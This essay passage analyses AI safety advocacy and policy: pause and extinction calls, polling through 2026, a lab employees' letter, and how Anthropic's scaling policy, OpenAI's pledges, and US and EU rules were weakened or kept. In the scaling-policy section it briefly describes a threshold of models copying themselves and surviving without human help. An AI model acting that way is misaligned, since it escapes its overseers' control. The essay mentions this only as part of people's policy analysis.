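One person who replied to Levin had asked between 20 and 40 policymakers what annoyed them about meetings, and none complained that people's ideas were too radical. The closest complaint was that visitors did not understand why their proposal could not move forward, for example because it needed a particular committee's approval. This is useful evidence, but the sample would not have included policymakers who considered a group too extreme to meet. Levin answered that radical proposals need more explanation and tend to involve more complicated procedures, so groups that make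 them are more likely to seem badly prepared.

Another reply, from someone with long experience in Washington, challenged the strategy of small wins. Congress now passes few bills, and they tend to be very large. Small proposals often get through only as part of a bill that Congress has to pass anyway.

Levin and the person who had questioned policymakers both approved of the extinction statement, but they disagreed about the TIME article. Levin regularly heard people cite "bombing datacenters" as an extreme idea. Sometimes this seemed to make a milder proposal sound reasonable, and sometimes people used it to argue that nobody should listen to "doomers". His account is anecdotal, but it suggests that demanding a drastic remedy may damage credibility more than describing a danger does.

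Soares, the president of Yudkowsky's institute, thinks advocates have usually been too timid. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he says he advised the drafters of SB 1047 to be much more explicit about extinction. After the veto, one drafter concluded that a slightly weaker bill might have passed. Soares instead noticed that politicians such as Ted Cruz and J. D. Vance talked about AI rules as a burden on an ordinary industry. He thought they had missed the point because the bill's backers had not stated it. He admits that the veto is consistent with both views.

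His other evidence comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blunt book he wrote with Yudkowsky. They asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said there was no time. But most elected officials declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised it privately would endorse it in public. Plain speech may therefore persuade politicians without making them feel free to repeat it, and the Overton window is about what they can say openly. Soares was also promoting the book, and his friend who had worked on SB 1047 pointed out that success in 2025 didn't show the same approach would have worked in 2023.

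### Radical demands and radical tactics

The hope that an extreme proposal will make a moderate one look reasonable depends on a positive radical flank effect. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested for this effect in 2022 in two online experiments with 2,772 people, one on animal rights and one on climate change. They kept the description of a moderate group the same and varied the demands and tactics of a second group in the same movement.

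Radical tactics, such as destroying property, increased support for the moderate group. Participants saw that group as less radical by comparison and identified with it more. Radical demands alone did not have this effect.

Markus Ostarek and colleagues later studied a real protest, surveying 1,415 people before and after the British climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted traffic on the M25, London's orbital motorway, for several days in November 2022. Support for the more moderate group Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and the increase was linked to greater awareness of Just Stop Oil. The study had no comparison group of people who had missed the news, so other events that month may have contributed.

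Yudkowsky made a radical demand but used an ordinary tactic, a magazine article. The experiments therefore give little reason to expect that his article helped moderates, though they don't show that it hurt them either. The airstrike proposal complicates the comparison. It was a demand for governments to use force, but someone who remembered only the phrase "bombing datacenters" might have mistaken it for a tactic.

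The moderate group in these experiments was also clearly separate from the radical one. In AI policy the two groups overlap socially, and opponents can easily treat them as one movement. Soares, for example, is friends with people who drafted SB 1047. The studies also measured what the public thought of campaign groups, whereas a legislator deciding whether to sponsor a bill has colleagues, donors and a party to consider.

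### What people would support by late 2026

In *Overton window shift amnesia* (2026), Holly Elmore argues that people forget how much the range of acceptable policy has moved. Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, recalls AI safety experts in Berkeley telling her in 2023 that a pause was nearly impossible. She compares people who forget the shift to older Americans who opposed same-sex marriage in 2000 and now believe they always supported it.

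Some of Elmore's examples are weaker than they appear. Former senator Mitt Romney called extinction risk from AI the country's most urgent priority in June 2026, but he had written a bill on the subject in 2024. Also in June 2026, the government used export controls to block access to Anthropic's most advanced models. Elmore calls this a partial pause, but the government restored access within weeks. Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, agreed with a newspaper column that development should stop if AI companies' dire warnings were true. He had dismissed those warnings a year earlier, so he may have been mocking the companies.

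The strongest evidence of change comes from the AI laboratories. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 of their employees published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing the automation of AI research. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures by 2 August.

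Two of the signatories had written sceptically about earlier proposals in dated pieces, so their earlier views can be checked without relying on recollections. In 2024, Jack Clark of Anthropic used a worldwide shutdown of AI development as an example of an unpopular idea. Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047 and was now working at OpenAI, wrote that failing to plan for a slowdown would be negligent.

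But the letter's demands were weaker than those of 2023. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and the policy specialist Peter Wildeford told Nolan that those he had spoken to wanted the ability to slow down later, not a pause. Shulman had argued for saving a pause until AI was automating its own improvement, so supporters of waiting can also cite the letter in support of their view.

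The open letter from frontier lab employees used the word "pace" rather than "pause". In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz considers this choice important to the letter's success and thinks the word "stop" would have lost it many signatures. One OpenAI employee called it the first letter of its kind that they found "meaningfully reasonable". The 2023 calls for a pause may have made this letter look moderate, or they may have discredited the word "pause". Soares welcomed the letter but criticized it for understating the danger.

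It acknowledged that the world still lacked the technical and governance tools to control the pace of AI. This supports the critics who said in 2023 that a pause was unworkable. But three years of waiting had not produced those tools either, and someone had to ask for them.

Readers of Mowshowitz's blog disagreed about whether the letter would change policy. One, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, said such letters give them cover to act. Another thought employees could pressure their managers but not a government reluctant to share control of a military technology. The letter prompted more detailed work, and within about a week AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offered tentative proposals for American regulation.

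A much stricter proposal also came before Congress in September 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would prohibit AI far more capable than humans and systems that have certain warning signs, and it would pause development of advanced AI. One objection, made in a November article in Reason magazine, is that the bill would criminalise AI already in use. Casar has since prioritised a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

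The Sanders–Casar bill has not become law, and its introduction is limited evidence of a wider Overton window, because Sanders has proposed policies that most senators reject throughout his career. Support from legislators in closely contested seats would be stronger evidence. Opposition to AI development has also grown for reasons other than safety. In July, Guggenheim (2026) reported in *AI & Tech Brief* that a moratorium on data centres was becoming a mainstream position among House Democrats, and much of the anger about data centres concerns electricity, water and local disruption.

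Public support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative offered. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters. Asked to choose between a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's and no regulation, 63% preferred the ban and 17% preferred no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the standards.

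This makes the early enthusiasm for a pause hard to interpret. In April 2023, 69% of Americans told YouGov they supported the six-month pause, but the question did not offer regulation as an alternative. The institute's figures also suggest that moderate rules did not need a radical proposal to be popular, since 78% preferred mandatory standards to no regulation when a ban was not an option.

### Calls, models and incidents

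Perhaps the calls made little difference, and people changed their minds because AI became more capable and visibly dangerous. One reader responding to Soares thought this explained nearly all of the shift in Washington. Soares replied that congressional staff had been receptive since the summer of 2023, and that officials learned about new evidence partly because blunt advocates showed it to them.

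Polls give a rough test for the general public. In January 2023, before GPT-4 and all three calls, 55% of Americans told Monmouth University they were at least somewhat worried that AI could threaten humanity's existence, up from 44% in 2015. When the Center for AI Safety released the extinction statement, it cited a recent poll in which 61% said AI threatened humanity's future. That poll was taken after GPT-4 and the pause letter but before the extinction statement. Its wording differed from Monmouth's, so the six-point difference may not be a real increase.

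In Pew Research Center polls, the share of people who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023. GPT-4's release and all three calls came between those polls, while millions of people were trying ChatGPT for the first time, so Pew's figures can't show how much each contributed.

Later polling is a problem for both explanations. Concern was 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025, although AI improved greatly. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, puts Pew's latest figure at 52%. Better models did not produce a steady rise in concern, and neither did the Statement on Superintelligence of autumn 2025, which gathered more than four times as many signatures as the pause letter.

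In 2026, pollsters also asked whether AI was developing too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a result from before Claude Mythos Preview was announced. YouGov (2026) and Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, report later results.

| Polling dates in 2026 | Source | Said "too fast" or "too quickly" | Main events since the previous poll |
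|---|---|---|---|
| 17–23 February | Pew Research Center | 63% | |
| 9–11 May | YouGov | 71% | Claude Mythos Preview announced, 7 April |
| 24–28 September | Labow | 64% | Anthropic's call for a way to pause, 4 June; OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach, 21 July; employee letter, 28 July; GPT-6 Astra released, 3 September |

The eight-point rise after Mythos Preview might be real, or it might come from the change of pollster. In Pew's survey, 16% were not sure, and 75% of the rest said AI was moving too quickly. Almost everyone in the September poll chose an answer, so the table could even hide a fall among people who gave an opinion. Views were also worsening before the spring's events. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 March, found Americans using AI more while thinking worse of it.

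However, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports growing worry in September, so incidents may have made the risks seem more serious without changing views about speed. Most people in Engagious's focus groups, though, had not heard of the Hugging Face breach.

Incidents explain the behaviour of officials and AI companies much better. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) credits Mythos Preview with pushing the Trump administration to control the release of advanced models, after years of warnings had failed to do so. The employee letter appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, which Sam Altman said had forced the company to pause its own training. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote that no laboratory could responsibly continue at full speed for much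 longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

But the breach can't explain everything the companies did. Almost seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic had called for an internationally coordinated way to pause. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) describes the company's concern that AI might soon improve itself without much human help. By one count that Mowshowitz quotes, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed the letter by the evening of its release, compared with 3% of OpenAI's. If the breach had been the main reason to sign, the company responsible for it might have had the higher share. Anthropic's chief executive had signed, though, which probably made it easier for his staff to sign.

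The 2023 calls may have influenced the content of the response more than its timing. Their supporters had already argued that a halt must be verifiable and include every major developer, and the employees asked in 2026 for tools to make something similar possible. Such influence would fit Kingdon's account of policy windows, which favour proposals that people have already discussed. But the employees faced the competition between companies every day, so they might have reached the same idea without the earlier calls.

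A poll that interviewed the same people in late May and mid-June 2023 would be a good test of how the extinction statement affected public opinion, because no major model came out in between. The pause letter's effect is much harder to isolate because the letter came out only eight days after GPT-4.

Support for slowing AI may also be becoming more partisan. In late May and early June 2026, YouGov found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In Labow's September figures, the shares were 76% and 54%. The change of pollster may explain part of the wider gap, but Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that Trump had argued against slowing down because China might gain an advantage. His opposition is a more likely cause of a new party divide than letters published three years earlier.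 Democrats and Republicans still gave similar priority to keeping AI under human control, so a proposal about control may be more likely to win votes from both parties than one about speed.

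## Promises and early rules that were later weakened

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its safety work fell behind its models. It withdrew the promise in February 2026. A retreat like this differs from a lost vote because people may already have relied on the promise or law, for example by taking a job, spending money on compliance or giving up a stronger demand. They may trust the next promise less, and a second version may be harder to win. But a measure that took effect can also leave behind staff, definitions or reporting habits, which a defeated bill rarely creates.

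An early success is worth less if it might be reversed. In the two-period model, a 50% chance that opponents will reverse a measure before it does any good halves the measure's value, which removes nearly all the advantage of trying early. This calculation leaves out any benefit that survives a reversal.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) sorted AI systems into safety levels, loosely based on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and put the company's own models at level 2. Level 3 would cover a model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic would test its models after every fourfold increase in effective computing power and at least every three months. It would stop training if a model came close to level 3 before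 the matching protections were ready, and it promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

| Version | Promise about pausing | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause training or delay release whenever protections lag behind capabilities | An extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Pause training of any model at least as capable as one that still lacks the security it needs | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
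| 3.4, July 2026 | Delay only if Anthropic is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, or if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures | In other cases Anthropic may pause but does not promise to |

In 2023 Anthropic made the pause a selling point. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, calls the pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect and says the company was adopting the whole policy "unilaterally". Anthropic's public announcement was a little less direct, saying the system "implicitly requires" a temporary pause.

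Anthropic added the exception for reckless rivals in the second version of its policy, in October 2024. By Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the exception was in a footnote, which also said that if the company used it, it would admit how dangerous AI had become and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic had also weakened smaller promises. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new level before its models reached the level below. In May, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, it narrowed its level 3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The company gave technical reasons for both changes, but outsiders have little way to tell a sensible correction from a change made to fit a launch date.

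The texts show that Anthropic qualified its promise in 2024 and dropped it as a general rule in 2026. Anthropic doesn't seem to have broken the promise while it was in force. It admitted some lapses in 2024, such as finishing a round of tests three days late, but it put level 3 protections in place in May 2025, when it could no longer rule out that a model needed them. Anthropic says the condition for a pause never arose.

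Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still contains two promises to delay, but both will be hard to trigger. Both require a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost or that helps double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic would also need clear evidence about its competitors' models or safety measures, which it concedes it will often lack.

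### How people judged the change

Anthropic (2026) attributes the rewrite partly to the difficulty of testing. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial did not clearly show that the risk was high. It adds that federal politics had turned away from safety and that no company could meet the strictest security standards alone. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

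Holden Karnofsky, who had promoted scaling policies in 2023, led the rewrite after joining Anthropic. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the company also wanted the change because the old policy gave it an incentive to deny that a model was dangerous, since admitting it could trigger a pause. Williams and Freund first disliked the change, then came to prefer it to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept. They note that it lowered none of the company's existing protections. But they think a pause would have credibly signaled danger, and that a published report admitting to high risk won't get the same reaction.

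Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also thinks the company was right to be open about the change, but he says it broke promises that people had relied on. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In 2023, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had scolded a critic for calling the conditions for a pause unclear. After Anthropic rewrote the policy, Hubinger said he had meant only that it drew clear lines, and had never claimed that the lines would stay the same. Habryka is recalling private conversations, but what Anthropic told the British government supports his account.

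Safety advocates who had vouched for the policy therefore also lost credibility, while those who had dismissed it gained credibility. Yudkowsky said he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. Nobody has measured how much trust fell among other groups, such as officials.

Anthropic's reading of the politics soon looked out of date. It announced Claude Mythos Preview six weeks after the rewrite, and federal officials became much more willing to act. By June the company was calling for an internationally coordinated way to pause, a collective version of its old promise. Whether its retreat made rivals less likely to agree is unknown. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks, and Williams and Freund fear that some will use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs. One way to check is to compare what each framework promised about pausing before and after February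 2026.

Many parts of the early voluntary policies survived. Anthropic still runs the filters it built to stop its models from helping with biological weapons, and it now publishes regular reports on the overall risk from its models, including models it uses only internally. The idea for the safety frameworks that California and New York now require also came partly from these policies.

### Whether a revisable promise is worth having

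Karnofsky argues that revisable promises can still get work done. Once a company has publicly set itself a target, missing it is embarrassing, and staff who need help from other departments can point to the target. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to build its filters against biological misuse. Competition or public pressure might have produced something similar without the policy, since OpenAI added its own safeguards two months after Anthropic did. But OpenAI had also adopted a framework within months of Anthropic's, and that may be why it added the safeguards.

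Habryka replied that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the terms whenever it likes. He agreed that Anthropic should abandon the old policy, which he considered unworkable, but wanted people to hold the company to account for having made the promise. According to Mowshowitz, many people who feared AI had treated scaling policies as a compromise, in which they tolerated continued development because companies would stop if it became too dangerous. If some of them would otherwise have campaigned for a law, the promise had an option cost even before Anthropic withdrew it.

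Both arguments fit the record because they concern promises that demand different amounts. Anthropic kept the ones it could meet at what it calls reasonable cost and gave up the one that might have stopped it from competing. Revisable promises seem to work fairly well for getting moderately expensive safety work done, but poorly for stopping a company in a race.

Making these promises harder to revise would help, for example by requiring an outside body to approve any weakening. Anthropic's board approves changes to the company's scaling policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, but the policy does not give the trust a veto. The fines in California's SB 53 may not apply to promises that appear only in the scaling policy, because Anthropic complies with that law through a separate document.

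### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. The company pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites people familiar with the team's work who said it never received that share. Quartz adds that managers repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned.

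The pledge had no agreed meaning. One of Kahn's sources did not know whether the team should get 20% every year or 5% a year for four years. The pledge also covered only the computing power OpenAI had "so far." If that power doubled every year, 20% of the mid-2023 amount would be only 1.25% of the total four years later. A more precise pledge would have been easier to enforce, but perhaps harder to obtain for that reason.

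When he left, Leike wrote that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied that Leike was right and that the company had much more to do. Goldman (2024) describes a plan to fold the team into OpenAI's wider research. Defenders could call this a reorganisation, since alignment work can continue without a separate team. But Fortune (2024) reported that about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by August. Many of their skills remained in use elsewhere. Leike joined Anthropic, and Sutskever founded his own company.

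OpenAI continued to make pledges after breaking this one. On the day Kahn's article appeared, it joined Anthropic and 14 other companies at a summit in Seoul in promising not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set. Governments had few alternatives and accepted the promise, though they may have trusted it less than they would have a year earlier.

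### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI had also promised to restrain itself through its structure. A non-profit board controlled the company and owed its duty to humanity, not to investors. On 17 November 2023, four of the board's six members dismissed Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman returned within five days. Two of the directors who had dismissed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board.

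The directors did not say they had acted because of AI risk. The interim chief executive denied that a specific disagreement about safety was the cause, and in March 2024 a law firm that had reviewed the events blamed a breakdown of trust. Toner later said that Altman had misled the board several times, including about the company's safety processes. By then many commentators had blamed effective altruism, a movement that funds much AI safety work and had ties to Toner and McCauley. The decision therefore damaged the reputation of safety advocates, most of whom had no part in it. The board's silence made the damage worse because it left others to guess at the motive.

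The failure also showed later boards that their formal power gave them little control. Employees wanted to protect a planned share sale and keep a leader they liked, and Microsoft could hire them all. To remove a chief executive over safety, a board would now need some staff support and evidence it could publish within hours. Toner and McCauley concluded that companies could not reliably govern themselves under pressure for profit, and called for regulation.

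Formal oversight of OpenAI continued. In 2024 the company set up a safety committee of directors with the power to delay a release, though that power will remain uncertain until the committee blocks something the company badly wants to release. A 2025 restructuring left the non-profit in control after negotiations with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Two watchdog groups still thought the company's governance needed reform. Their dossier, described in Fortune (2025), used legal documents and insiders' accounts to question OpenAI's leadership and commitment to safety.

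### The executive order of 2023

President Biden's October 2023 executive order required developers to report on the training of any model that used more than 10²⁶ calculations. President Trump revoked it on the first day of his second term, less than 15 months later. The Commerce Department had proposed detailed reporting rules but never finished them.

The order's threshold outlasted it, and SB 1047 and the later state laws all used the same figure. In April 2025 Trump's budget office rewrote Biden's instructions to federal agencies but kept the agencies' chief AI officers and a requirement to manage the risks of high-impact uses.

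The order probably made federal AI rules more partisan for a time, since Trump had campaigned on repealing it. But in June 2026, 17 months after the revocation, his own administration introduced a second version, a framework for testing advanced models. The framework was voluntary, and the administration introduced it only because of Mythos Preview, but the gap was far shorter than those after the failed health and climate reforms. This suggests that the revocation did limited lasting harm, though companies have good reason to consider how long the last order stayed in force when deciding how much to spend on complying with the next one.

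### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act became law in August 2024, with duties that start in stages. The rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year delay. That November, the European Commission proposed postponing these rules by up to 16 months, mainly because the technical standards companies needed were late. It also proposed ending companies' duty to train their staff in using AI and having governments encourage such training instead.

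This retreat mostly spared the parts of the Act that safety advocates had wanted, although Leicht had worried about them tying themselves to the whole bill. The Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, and the Commission left the main ones unchanged. Most leading American developers signed a code of practice that explains how to meet these duties and includes a chapter on severe risks. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only that chapter.

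Postponement itself does harm, because it rewards companies that bet on it. A firm that hired compliance staff in 2025 would have spent money for nothing, at least for a while, and may wait next time. New legislation also seems to have become harder to pass. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw a companion proposal on liability for harm caused by AI because it saw no prospect of agreement. However, European leaders were by then worried about falling behind the United States and China in many industries, and that worry may have caused both the AI Act's troubles and the liability proposal's failure.

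### The American and British institutes

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, and both countries have since changed governing party. The institutes' histories are therefore a rough test of Leicht's advice to build public institutions first.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Early funding | £100 million, for the taskforce that became the institute | About $10 million in its first budget |
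| Change of government | July 2024 | January 2025 |
| New name | AI Security Institute, February 2025 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, June 2025 |
| Change of emphasis | Towards crime and national security, away from bias | Towards national security and American competitiveness |

Both institutes outlasted the executive order. The American institute's director left in February 2025, and the commerce secretary, announcing its new name, complained that officials had used security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. But the institute kept its testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and later that year it helped OpenAI fix security flaws in one of its products. The British institute kept growing and ran its own tests of Mythos Preview in 2026.

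This supports Leicht's view that institutions are a first step that demands little, though a comparison of two countries can't establish why one institute did better. The British institute had more money and could hire experienced researchers from AI companies. It also had an easier political start, because Labour had not campaigned against it, whereas Trump had promised to repeal the order that gave the American institute much of its early work. Neither institute began with a law protecting it, so legal protection doesn't explain the difference.

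The institutes may have done little harm to later safety efforts because they asked so little of companies. Developers gave them access voluntarily, and neither institute could block a release. Both also had to drop the word "safety" from their names to stay in favour. By 2026 policymakers seemed to be listening to the institutes, as Leicht had expected. A developer's refusal to hand over a model would test his expectation better, because neither institute started out with the power to insist.
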